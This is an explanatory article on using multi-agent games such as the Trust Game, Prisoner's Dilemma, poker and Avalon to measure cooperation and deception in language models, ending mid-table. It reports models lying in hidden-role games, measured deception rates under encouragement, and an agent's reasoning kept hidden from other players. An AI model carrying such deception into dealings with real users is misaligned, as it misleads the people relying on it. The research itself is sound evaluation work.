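# Multi-agent games as tests of cooperation and deception in language models

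## What a game benchmark is and how a language model plays one

A game benchmark is a test in which language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play a game against one another or against fixed programs. Researchers use the moves and results as evidence of how well the models plan, how readily they cooperate, and whether they can lie convincingly or catch another player lying. A written exam can no longer separate models once they all score near the top. In a game, the difficulty depends on the opponent, so researchers can keep ranking models as long as they differ, as Guertler, Cheng and colleagues argued in *TextArena* (2025). Games can also test cooperation and deception more directly than a written exam, because both require at least two parties and an exam has only one.

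### The terms

In game theory, a game is any situation with fixed rules in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. Chess and auctions are both examples. The payoff is the number a player receives at the end of a round or game, and the rules give players a reason to pursue it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates most of the other terms. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on a competition between language-model agents, gives typical payoffs: two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

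A strategy is a plan for every situation the game can produce, such as "always defect" or "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move." A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts one round, mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone to cooperating lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another outcome, as it is here, where each player gets 1 from mutual defection and would get 3 from mutual cooperation.

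In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. In a mixed-motive game, the players gain from cooperating but are also tempted to act against one another. When two people haggle over a used car, for example, both want the sale, but each wants the better price. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player does better by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest case, and a larger one is a lake that every fisherman is tempted to overfish.

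A game has hidden information when a player cannot see everything that affects the result, such as the opponent's cards in poker. In a one-round game, players meet only once. In a repeated game, they play the same game many times and see the earlier results, so if one player defects in the first of five rounds, the other has four rounds to respond.

Work on language models often uses three games. One is the Trust Game, in which one player receives some money and may send any part of it to a second player. The amount sent grows, usually threefold, before it reaches the second player, who then decides how much, if any, to send back.

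In poker, each player bets on cards that the others can't see. The best hand wins if two or more players stay in until the betting ends, but a player with a bad hand can win by betting until everyone else gives up.

Avalon secretly assigns each player to a good team that tries to complete missions or an evil team that tries to sabotage them. The evil players know who their teammates are, but most good players don't know which team anyone else is on. The evil players therefore have to persuade others to include them on missions, while the good players try to work out who is lying.

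### One turn, step by step

In these tests a model takes in text and returns text, so it needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software and prompts that turn the state of the game into text and the model's reply into a move. Its core can be very short. In the sample script that Guertler and colleagues published, the loop has three lines, which fetch the text for the current player, pass it to the model, and send the reply to the game.

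One decision in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma from *MINDGAMES* runs as follows.

1. The game program holds the full state and writes out the part that one player may see: the player's number, the length of the match, the payoffs, the format for a move, and the messages so far.
2. The model reads this text, may reason at length in private, and replies. In the chat phase any text will do. In the decision phase the reply must contain a choice in brackets for each opponent, either cooperate or defect.
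3. A parser finds those choices in the reply and checks that the rules allow them.
4. The program updates the state and writes the next text. After the last round the player with the highest total receives +1 and the others −1.
5. The log keeps, for each player, the name of the model, its opponents, every text it saw, every reply it gave and the final reward.

The harness can shape the result at each of these steps, including parsing. When a reply in this game contains no valid choice, the program substitutes "cooperate" and continues. The game then shows an error rate of zero, and a count of cooperative moves may include some that no model chose. The log keeps the literal reply, so an analyst can find these substitutions. Other games in the same competition were much stricter. In Codenames, a word-association game, a team that gave an illegal clue immediately lost the match. *AvalonBench*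 (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) avoided strict formats by using a second language model to translate free prose into a move, so that a sentence proposing players 1, 3 and 4 became the team {1, 3, 4}.

The harness also determines what the model remembers, because the model sees only what is in the prompt for each call. An Avalon game usually runs to 15 or 20 rounds of discussion, which was more text than the models of 2023 could take in. Light and colleagues therefore had the model write a running summary of the game and work from that. A model playing this way may forget an accusation because the summary left it out.

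Privacy matters just as much in hidden-role games such as Avalon, Werewolf or Mafia, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing team. Tungsten, a team in the *MINDGAMES* competition, found that its simplest agent often revealed its role in public when it played for the Mafia. The team then let the model reason in a separate block, which the harness removed before the other players saw the message. Without that block, the model seems very bad at deception, but much of that is because the harness shows its reasoning to the other players.

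Researchers can check how much of a result comes from the interface. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models through a war game played entirely in text. All the models used the same harness, but each played with the settings that had worked best for it in trials. The researchers then gave nine of the models, ranging from first place to last, a quiz of 200 questions about real positions from the game. All nine answered at least 96% correctly. Differences in reading this small cannot explain the gap between the first-placed model, which won 96 of its 100 games, and the last-placed model, which won 4.

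### From laboratory games to public arenas

People played these games in laboratories long before language models did. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) dates the study of the public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, to the early 1950s. Economists have run the Trust Game with volunteers since the 1990s, using the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. Computer programs began playing in 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments between them. *CoopEval* (2026) traces the research from those tournaments through the learning algorithms of the 1990s and 2000s to language models.

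*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a program essentially solved two-player poker with fixed bet sizes in 2015, and that by 2018 programs played the no-limit version at a superhuman level without solving it. Those programs were designed only for poker, whereas a general-purpose language model can play both poker and other games, such as Avalon.

The first game benchmarks for language models appeared in 2023 and 2024, and they differed widely in whom the models played against. Light and colleagues used simple rule-based programs as opponents. *MAgIC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used two hidden-role games and three scenarios from game theory, with GPT-4 as the reference opponent, a fixed player that every tested model faces so that scores do not depend on which other models are tested. GTBench (2024) collected ten two-player games. γ-Bench (Huang and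 colleagues) used eight classic games, played by ten copies of one model. This is called a uniform group, while a group of different models is called a mixed group.

Public arenas followed in 2025. TextArena opened with more than 57 games and let anyone enter a model or play against one. The *MINDGAMES* competition, run on the same software, drew 944 agents from 76 teams and logged 29,571 games. Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle started Game Arena with chess. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced the addition of Werewolf and poker, and presented Werewolf as a test of both detecting and practising manipulation. By November 2026 the suite that Plomecka and colleagues describe had ten games. Seven are zero-sum throughout and only bargaining is plainly not, so most of the suite has little to do with cooperation between rivals.

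An individual can now run such a test without a laboratory. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 building a harness for the hidden-role game Blood on the Clocktower and having models play it. The rankings come from 386 games in which copies of one model played as the good team and copies of another played as the evil team.

### Skill and disposition

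The same move in a game can reflect a model's skill or its disposition. Skill is what the model can do when told to win, and disposition is what it tends to do when the choice is left to it. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the research funder Cooperative AI Foundation, uses deception as an example, distinguishing the ability to deceive from the tendency to do so. Much of the literature calls these two properties "capability" and "propensity", but *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "disposition" for both.

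Voudouris and colleagues also explain that measuring a capability requires varying the difficulty of the task, while measuring a propensity requires varying the incentives. An engineer similarly learns how fragile a glass is by varying the force and noting when it breaks. In Avalon, a researcher who wants to know how well a model lies should test it against increasingly skilled opponents. To learn how inclined it is to lie, the researcher should vary the reward for lying, or whether the prompt suggests it. A single match under a single prompt tests only one level of difficulty and one set of incentives.

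*DecepEval* (2026) provides direct evidence that models with similar capability can differ in honesty. It compared models on coding, tool use and long tasks, under neutral conditions and under conditions that encouraged deception. At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more under encouragement than GPT models did, and the encouragement raised their rates by more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar deception rates although their capability scores differed. In tool use, however, stronger models generally deceived less. None of these tasks is a game, so the rates do not carry over to Avalon, but they are a good reason not to infer a model's honesty from its capability.

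Games tend to mix a model's ability to deceive with its willingness to do so. Several teams in the *MINDGAMES* competition reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing for the Mafia, which the report attributes to training on human feedback that favours truthful answers. If such a model loses, it may be bad at lying or reluctant to lie, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that deceives the whole table because it was prompted to win as a werewolf has followed instructions within the rules, so its deception doesn't show whether it would mislead anyone without such a prompt.

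Benchmarks can score cooperation in opposite ways, so a model that plays the same way throughout could rank first on one measure and last on another. In *MAgIC*, a model's "rationality" score rises with every round in which it betrays the others in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Huang and colleagues also found that spontaneous cooperation lowered a model's score in games that reward betrayal. The competition described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) instead scored agents by the share of players who ended up cooperating.

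Cooperative moves are ambiguous too. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a model may cooperate because it is too weak a strategist to see what defecting would bring, and that observers could mistake this for safe behaviour. This warning still applies to weaker models and more complicated rules, but it has lost some force as models have improved. In one of Patel's games, an evil player had its own leader accuse it to make the leader look honest, and the trick won the game. The most cooperative model is also not necessarily the best partner. In its call for research, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the foundation adds that an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit, and that few people would deploy one.

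A game result might be taken to show that model A is a better deceiver than model B, or a more reliable partner, but these claims need different evidence. Deceiving well is a skill, so matches in which every model is told to win can support the first claim. Reliability is mostly a matter of disposition, so the second claim needs games in which the model stood to gain by defecting, was capable of working that out, and had no instructions to cooperate or defect.

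## Choosing a game by what its payoffs reward

Whether a move is evidence of cooperation depends on the game's payoffs. If sending money to a stranger is the best-paying move available, a model that sends it may only be maximizing its own payoff. If sending lowers the model's own payoff, the transfer might be evidence of cooperation. Anyone choosing a game therefore has to work out first what a player who cared only about its own payoff would do, because only a move that differs from that player's can be evidence of cooperation.

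### The Trust Game

Suppose the sender starts with 10 and the receiver with nothing. The sender passes on an amount *s*, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns an amount *r* out of the 3*s* now in hand. The payoffs are:

- sender: 10 − *s* + *r*
- receiver: 3*s* − *r*

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. The receiver moves last, so returning a unit lowers the receiver's payoff by one and brings no later benefit. A self-interested receiver therefore returns 0. A sender who foresees this expects to finish with 10 − *s*, which is highest when *s* is 0, so the sender sends nothing and keeps 10. The receiver gets 0, and the total is 10.

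If the sender sends all 10 and the receiver splits the resulting 30 equally, each finishes with 15, which is more than either gets in the self-interested solution.

The two payoffs add up to 10 + 2*s*, because *r* cancels out. The pair's total earnings therefore depend only on the amount sent, while the amount returned affects how they are split. The sender gains if *r* is larger than *s*, that is, if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled money. A single "trust" score averaged over both roles would mix a decision about creating money with a decision about dividing it.

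Most people do not play the self-interested solution. The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the game in 1995, and 55 of their 60 senders sent something, according to EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics. EconPort lists altruism as a rival explanation, so the result doesn't prove that the senders trusted anyone. The page suggests a control in which the second player cannot return anything, so any money sent can't be an investment.

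The starting amounts matter too. Berg and colleagues gave both players $10, but in the version above the receiver starts with nothing. A sender who dislikes inequality and expects no return would then still send 2.5, which leaves both players with 7.5. If both players start with 10, the same sender has no reason to send anything. The Trust Game prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the sender's money and the multiplier but not the receiver's starting amount. The prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also omits it. Adding a sentence that states this amount would mean the model doesn't have to guess it.

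### The Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like this, with player A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and a self-interested player can choose it without guessing what B will do. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each.

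The sender in the Trust Game does need to predict what the receiver will do. *CoopEval* shows this with a version that gives each player two options. If the sender invests, it gets 10 when the receiver shares and 0 when the receiver keeps everything. If it doesn't invest, it gets 6 or 4, so investing is better only if the receiver shares. To conclude that investing is a mistake, the sender has to notice that the receiver always gets more by keeping.

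This extra step makes the result harder to read. A model that invests may be trusting, or may have failed to think one move ahead. *CoopEval* also includes the Traveler's Dilemma, which takes more steps of reasoning. Each player names a price from $2 to $5 and receives the lower of the two prices. If the prices differ, the player who named the higher one also gives $2 to the other. Naming $4 against an opponent's $5 earns more than matching it, as does naming $3 against $4, and the reasoning ends with both players at $2. A model that names $5 could be cooperative or could have stopped reasoning early. In general, the more reasoning it takes to find the self-interested move, the more the game tests skill rather than disposition.

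In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that would cooperate with a cooperator may still defect because it predicts that the other player will defect. A single round without communication cannot distinguish this model from one that would defect even against a cooperator.

The exact payoffs also matter. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and gives the other player 3. *CoopEval* uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the player gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the temptation to defect differs. Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, played simple programs against one another over many rounds and found that different programs won under different payoffs, even similar ones.

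Language models also react to changes that should not matter, such as multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the game formally identical. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which covers 12,000 pairings in five languages, the scale of the payoffs changed how much the models cooperated, and the effect varied by model and language. A cooperation rate measured at one scale could therefore be partly a response to the size of the numbers.

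A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of *N* players decides how much to pay into a pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *R*, and all players share the result equally. Each unit a player pays in returns *R*/*N* units to that player. The game is a dilemma only when *R* is between 1 and *N*, as Huang and colleagues explain. Each contribution then raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own.

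The prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* gives four players $20 each, and every player receives an amount equal to half the total contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with $40. If nobody contributes, each keeps $20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with $50 and the others with $30 each. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, as defecting is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

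Contributions vary in amount, so they give more detail than a choice between two moves. Researchers can also change the multiplier to check whether a model understands the game. Huang and colleagues did this and found that GPT-3.5 kept contributing similar amounts even when the pot returned nothing. They concluded that the model did not understand the rules. Without that check, an analyst could have mistaken the contributions for public spirit. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but the check takes little effort and works on any model.

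### Poker and Avalon

Two-player poker is zero-sum, so the players have nothing to cooperate over. (With three or more at the table, two players could gain by secretly working together against a third, which the rules of poker forbid.)

Deception is part of good play in poker. If a player bets heavily only with strong hands, an opponent who notices will fold to those bets, and the strong hands will earn very little. A good strategy therefore includes some bluffs, and the right number can be calculated. A bluff is deceptive because it is meant to make the opponent believe something false, but scrupulously honest people bluff at poker too. A language model's bluffs are evidence of how well it plays under hidden information, but they are almost no help in predicting whether it would lie to a customer.

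Competitive play is also a poor guide to cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. The models all scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap is inexact because Opus played only against fixed programs, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated, so a different set of opponents would not have closed the gap.

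*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts interactions between models into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive. Avalon is harder to classify because it is cooperative within each team and competitive between teams. Teammates win or lose together, so a player has no reason to betray its side. Good teamwork in Avalon therefore shows that a model can coordinate with a partner who shares its goal, but not that it would resist a temptation to cheat that partner.

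The rules also determine which players deceive. An evil player who tells the truth about its role will almost certainly lose, so its lies result from the role it was assigned, as do those of a model prompted to win as a werewolf.

Testing whether a model chooses to deceive requires a game that allows lying without assigning it. The Trust Game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game all meet this requirement if players can exchange messages. In the Trust Game, for example, a receiver might promise to return half the money and then keep it all, even though the rules didn't call for a promise. A single round without messages offers almost no way to deceive. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran their 24 mixed-motive games both with and without communication, which makes it possible to see what the messages change.

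A repeated game allows deception even without words, because a player can cooperate for several rounds to win trust and then exploit it. Xie and colleagues warn that a cooperation rate would count most of this behaviour as cooperative. A model may also play this way because of its prompt. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, one team's prompt for GPT-5 included the strategy of cooperating early to build trust and defecting later, so an analyst who saw only the moves could have attributed the team's plan to the model.

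The table compares the games as players usually meet them, with the first three limited to one round.

| Game | Who gains from cooperating | Deception | What an observer can see | What the result cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game | Both players, if the receiver returns more than the sender gave up | Chosen; needs messages | Amount sent, share returned, promises kept or broken | Whether the sender was trusting, generous or short-sighted |
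| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both players, compared with mutual defection | Chosen; needs messages | The move, and whether it matches what the player promised | Whether a defector was greedy or expected betrayal |
| Public goods game | The whole group, though each member does better by not paying | Chosen; needs messages | Size of contributions, and how they change with the multiplier | Whether a low contributor was selfish or pessimistic about the others |
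| Two-player poker | Nobody | Optimal in some hands | Chips won, and bets made with weak cards | Willingness to cooperate, or to lie outside the game |
| Avalon | Players on the same team | Required of the evil team | Wins in each role, votes, false statements | Whether the model would lie without an evil role |

### How scoring can change the game

A benchmark turns the players' final payoff totals into a score, which can change what they are competing for and so produce a different game from the one in the rules.

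In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in *MINDGAMES*, players choose separately for each opponent whether to cooperate or defect. After five rounds, the player with the highest total receives +1 and everyone else receives −1. Players who tie for first place all receive +1.

| Course of the match | Points (A, B, C) | Final reward (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate throughout | 30, 30, 30 | +1, +1, +1 |
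| All three defect throughout | 10, 10, 10 | +1, +1, +1 |
| All cooperate until B defects against both others in round 5 | 27, 34, 27 | −1, +1, −1 |
| A defects against both others in round 1, then all three defect | 18, 11, 11 | +1, −1, −1 |
| B and C cooperate with each other; every other choice is to defect | 10, 20, 20 | −1, +1, +1 |

In the first two matches, the players earn a combined total of either 90 or 30 points, but the final reward is the same. The joint gain from cooperating, which makes the Prisoner's Dilemma a social dilemma, no longer affects that reward.

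Suspecting that B will defect in the last round gives A a reason to defect first. If A cooperates until then and B does defect, A finishes with 27 points and loses. If A defects at the start and everyone defects from then on, A finishes with only 18 points but wins. Giving up 9 points to win is sensible under this scoring, though it would be foolish if the goal were to maximize points. Defecting first only protects A against another player's defection. If A were sure the others would cooperate to the end, it would gain nothing by defecting, because a three-way tie already gives it +1.

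In the last match in the table, A defects every time, which can't be a mistake in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but still comes last because B and C earn points from each other. Cooperation still helps under this scoring, but as a way for two players to beat the third. This may have happened in the competition. One team, RLGaming, reported that its fine-tuned agents drifted towards defecting every time, and its small model won 1.9% of its 257 games in the final stage. The model may have had other weaknesses, but a player that always defects can fall behind only if the other two earn points from each other.

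The effect is simpler with two players. *Skill Issue* (2026) uses the same payoffs over ten rounds, and the player with the higher total wins. Only the margin matters, so the game is effectively zero-sum. Defecting improves a player's margin in a round by 5 points whatever the other player does, from 0 to +5 against a cooperator and from −5 to 0 against a defector. If one player defects against a cooperator in round 1 and both defect in the remaining nine rounds, the first player wins 14 to 9. If both cooperated in all ten rounds, each would score 30 points and neither would win.

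*SODE* (2026) also uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but its prompt tells the model to maximise its total score, so 30 points are better than 14. Although the two studies use the same payoff matrix and the same name for the game, their cooperation rates aren't directly comparable, because defecting is a way to win in *Skill Issue* but may forfeit more than half of the available points in *SODE*.

A model may also misunderstand the scoring. In a sample match from *MINDGAMES*, the prompt includes the rule that the highest score wins, but one player announces in the chat that its goal is to maximise its own score. These goals are different because a player can score many points and still lose, as A did with 27. When a model plays for points and the benchmark counts only first places, a poor ranking may reflect that confusion rather than a lack of strategic skill.

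Scores that fall when a model cooperates are also easy to misread. In Huang and colleagues' public goods game, a model earns the top score by contributing nothing, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect 100 means it never contributed.

### From the question to the game

The choice of a game can follow these steps.

1. **Write down the claim the test should support, and decide whether it concerns skill or disposition.**

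2. **Pick a game in which the behaviour could occur for the right reason.** For skill at lying in conversation, use Avalon or another hidden-role game and tell every model to win. For skill at concealing information through bets, use poker. For willingness to rely on a stranger or to repay one, use the Trust Game; for willingness to pass up a gain at a partner's expense, the Prisoner's Dilemma; for willingness to contribute to a group, a public goods game. To find out whether a model lies unprompted, add messages to one of these last three and leave any advice about strategy out of the prompt.

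3. **Solve the game for a self-interested player, using the final score.** The round payoffs are not enough if the benchmark later converts them into wins. In a test of disposition, the cooperative move must cost the player something under the final score. If it doesn't, change the numbers or the scoring. The simplest remedy is to report each player's own total and tell the models that this total is what counts.

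4. **Check that the models can find the self-interested move.** Ask each model, in a separate conversation, which move would earn it the most against a given opponent. A model that answers correctly and cooperates anyway has given much better evidence than one that cooperates and gets the answer wrong.

5. **Add a version in which the suspected motive should disappear.** In the Trust Game, remove the receiver's ability to return money. In the public goods game, set the multiplier to zero. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the motive was probably something else. For claims about deception, run a silent version as well.

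6. **Try the game on a few models, and vary the payoffs.** All six models in *CoopEval* defected throughout in one-round dilemmas, so a single game of that kind could not have ranked them. Raising the cost of cooperation in small steps, from nothing upwards, may reveal the point at which each model stops cooperating. Two models that both defect at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may give way at very different prices.

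## Measuring cooperation with the Trust Game and other one-round games

Researchers can test a language model with the same procedure used in Trust Game experiments with people and compare its results with human averages. Those experiments also show how to separate trust from generosity and from a liking for risk, either of which can also lead a player to send money.

### The original experiment and the human averages

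Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, who introduced the game, gave $10 to every student in two rooms and paired each student with a stranger in the other room. Even the experimenters could not tell who had made which decision, so nobody could earn a reputation by being generous.

The first 32 senders sent very different amounts. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, five sent all $10, eight sent between $1 and $3, and two sent nothing. Cox (2004) reports in *How to identify trust and reciprocity* that they sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, a loss of 50 cents. Few receivers returned close to the average. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partners had sent.

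Another 28 pairs read a summary of these results before they played. Senders gave about as much as before, $5.36 on average, but the average return rose to $6.46, so sending now made a profit.

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that receivers returned 37.2% of the multiplied money on average. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use this figure as their human baseline in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. When the money sent is tripled, receivers who return this share give back $1.12 for each dollar sent, so senders roughly break even. Affonso also gives human averages for the other common one-round games. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing.

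| Game | Measure | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, sender | Share of starting money sent | About 50% |
| Trust Game, receiver | Share of tripled money returned | About 37% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Players who cooperate | About 37% |
| Public goods game | Share of starting money contributed | About 38% |
| Dictator game | Share given away | 20–30% |
| Ultimatum game | Share offered | About 40% |

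These averages depend on how the experimenters ran the game. For example, the summary of *Trust games* reports that receivers returned less when the multiplier was lower, and that people sent less to a simulated counterpart. If a prompt tells a language model that it is playing against another AI, the usual human average for the amount sent is therefore probably too high a baseline, because it comes largely from people who were playing with people.

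### Running the game with a language model

A basic test has five steps.

1. **Write one prompt for each role.** State both players' starting amounts, the multiplier, who the other player is, and that there is only one round. Either give both roles the same goal or give neither a goal. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), the receiver's prompt includes the information that each player's goal is to earn more, but the sender's prompt doesn't. A low return under that prompt may simply be obedience.

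2. **Ask the sender for an amount, many times, in fresh conversations.** The same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) used 100 simulations.

3. **Ask in a separate conversation how much the model expects to get back.** Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, asked what the model would expect if it sent the full $10.

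4. **Ask the receiver about every amount it could receive.** With $10 and tripling, these are $3, $6 and so on up to $30, each in its own conversation.

5. **Run the controls** described below.

The main results are the share sent, the share returned, and how the share returned varies with the amount received. One receiver might always return 30% of what it gets, while another returns nothing from $15 or less and 60% from anything larger. Averaged over the ten possible amounts, both return 30%. But a sender who sends all $10 gets $9 back from the first receiver and $18 from the second, so sending everything is profitable only with the second.

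Asking about every amount also avoids a problem with live pairs. A receiver who gets nothing cannot return anything, so counting those games as zero returns would make a receiver paired with stingy senders look untrustworthy. Analysts should leave those games out when calculating the share returned.

The multiplier determines what share of the money a receiver must return for the sender to break even. The experiment in *Measuring Trust* gave senders up to $15 and doubled what they sent, so a sender needed half of the doubled money back, rather than the third needed with tripling. If a receiver returns 40%, the sender loses money with doubling but profits with tripling.

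A game called a "Trust Game" may have different rules from Berg's, so it is worth checking them. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, so neither decides how to respond to a transfer. The results therefore have no share sent or returned to compare with Berg's.

### Separating trust from generosity and risk

Cox defines a trusting transfer as one larger than the sender would want to give if nothing could come back. As a control, Cox had a second group of senders play a dictator game with the same starting amounts and tripling but no possibility of a return.

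Senders gave $5.97 on average in the Trust Game and $3.63 in the control. About 61% of the money can therefore be explained without trust, and the remaining $2.34 depended on the prospect of a return. The control has to keep the tripling because it makes giving cheaper, with each dollar that reaches the other player costing the sender 33 cents. Cox's senders gave away 36% of their money in the control, compared with 20–30% in an ordinary dictator game.

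Receivers also need a control, because a receiver who has been sent $10 holds $40 while the sender has nothing, and might share out of a dislike of inequality rather than gratitude. Cox gave another group the same unequal amounts, but with no transfer from a sender. This group gave $2.06 on average, while receivers in the Trust Game returned $4.94. The $2.88 difference is evidence that receivers were repaying a kindness.

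The other rival explanation is risk-taking. A sender might see the receiver as a gamble with decent odds, no different from a slot machine. To test this, the experimenter can replace the receiver's decision with a random device that returns money at stated odds, such as those in the human data. The other player should still get the money that the device doesn't return, so that generosity has the same effect as before.

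Here is an invented example with two models, each starting with $10.

| What decides the return | Model A sends | Model B sends |
|---|---|---|
| The other player (Trust Game) | $6 | $5 |
| A random device | $5 | $1 |
| Nothing can come back (dictator game) | $3 | $0 |

Model A sends $6 in the Trust Game. Generosity explains half of that, because the model gives $3 even when nothing can come back. It sends another $2 when a device might return some money, which shows a willingness to gamble at those odds. Only the last $1 depends on a player making the decision. For model B, that part is $4, so its transfer depends far more on the other player, even though it sends less in total. A model's stated expectation helps explain this last part, since the model may send more to a player simply because it expects a better return than the device offers.

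Language models differ in generosity and willingness to take risks. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* compared four model families with people. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game. In a game in which opening more boxes earns more money but risks setting off a bomb, GPT was more cautious than people, while DeepSeek and Qwen were less so. So if GPT and Qwen sent the same amount in a Trust Game, the shares explained by generosity and by willingness to take risks could differ between them.

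The subtraction assumes that a player has the same preferences in every version. One of Cox's referees doubted this, arguing that the three games might bring to mind different norms of fairness. The objection may be stronger for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about dictator games and could reproduce the usual answer. This risk is lower if the prompts differ only in the sentence about returns and never name the game. The prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, however, names the game at the start, describing the task as a standard trust-game experiment.

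### What language models do

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie and Chen (2024) asked whether models could stand in for people in social science. They found that models generally sent money in Trust Games, and that GPT-4's behaviour was close to that of people. However, *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models.

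*LLMsPark* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, tested 15 models, mostly from 2023, on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Trust Game, a dictator game, the stone-taking game Nim, and a hidden-role game called Who Is Spy. In its Trust Game, both players choose at once whether to cooperate, which costs a coin, or to cheat, which costs nothing. If both cooperate, each gets double their coin back. If both cheat, neither gets anything. A player who cheats against a cooperator earns the most. The game therefore has the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma and differs from Berg's Trust Game.

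*LLMsPark* turns results into Elo ratings. Every model starts at 1,000, and each match moves up to 32 points from the loser to the winner, with more points for an unexpected win. If the winner is the player with more coins, a cooperator can never win a single round, since it draws with another cooperator and loses to a cheat. The one-round rating then largely measures cheating. CharacterGLM came first with 1,343. GPT-4 cooperated by default and came twelfth of 14 with 872, so its low rating reflects cooperation rather than poor play. However, GPT-4 betrayed its opponent by default in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, although the incentives were the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training favoured trustworthiness, but this wouldn't explain the betrayal. The name or description of the game may have mattered more.

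By 2026, models differed widely. Affonso reports trust indices from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The trust category combines three games, including a ten-round version of Berg's game, so these aren't purely one-round results. The study's dictator game doesn't triple the amount sent, so it can't replace Cox's control.

Yan and colleagues measured how much models expect receivers to return. They showed a model five past transactions and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. They then simulated five new transactions using that answer, showed them to the model in a fresh prompt, and repeated this 30 times. Because each prompt contained only five transactions, the influence of the starting data faded, and the answers settled around the model's own expectation. Of 20 models, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected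 lower returns than people give. These expectations, which the study calls "trustworthiness priors", are predictions about other players, so they are only weak evidence of how much a model would return itself.

Kumar and colleagues ran the most useful recent test because it included a random device and a dictator game. They trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents about people who use chatbots. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. They then had each copy play as sender, sometimes with a record of ten earlier exchanges involving the same receiver.

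| Who controls the return, and the record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | About $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Device, generous record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Device, exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

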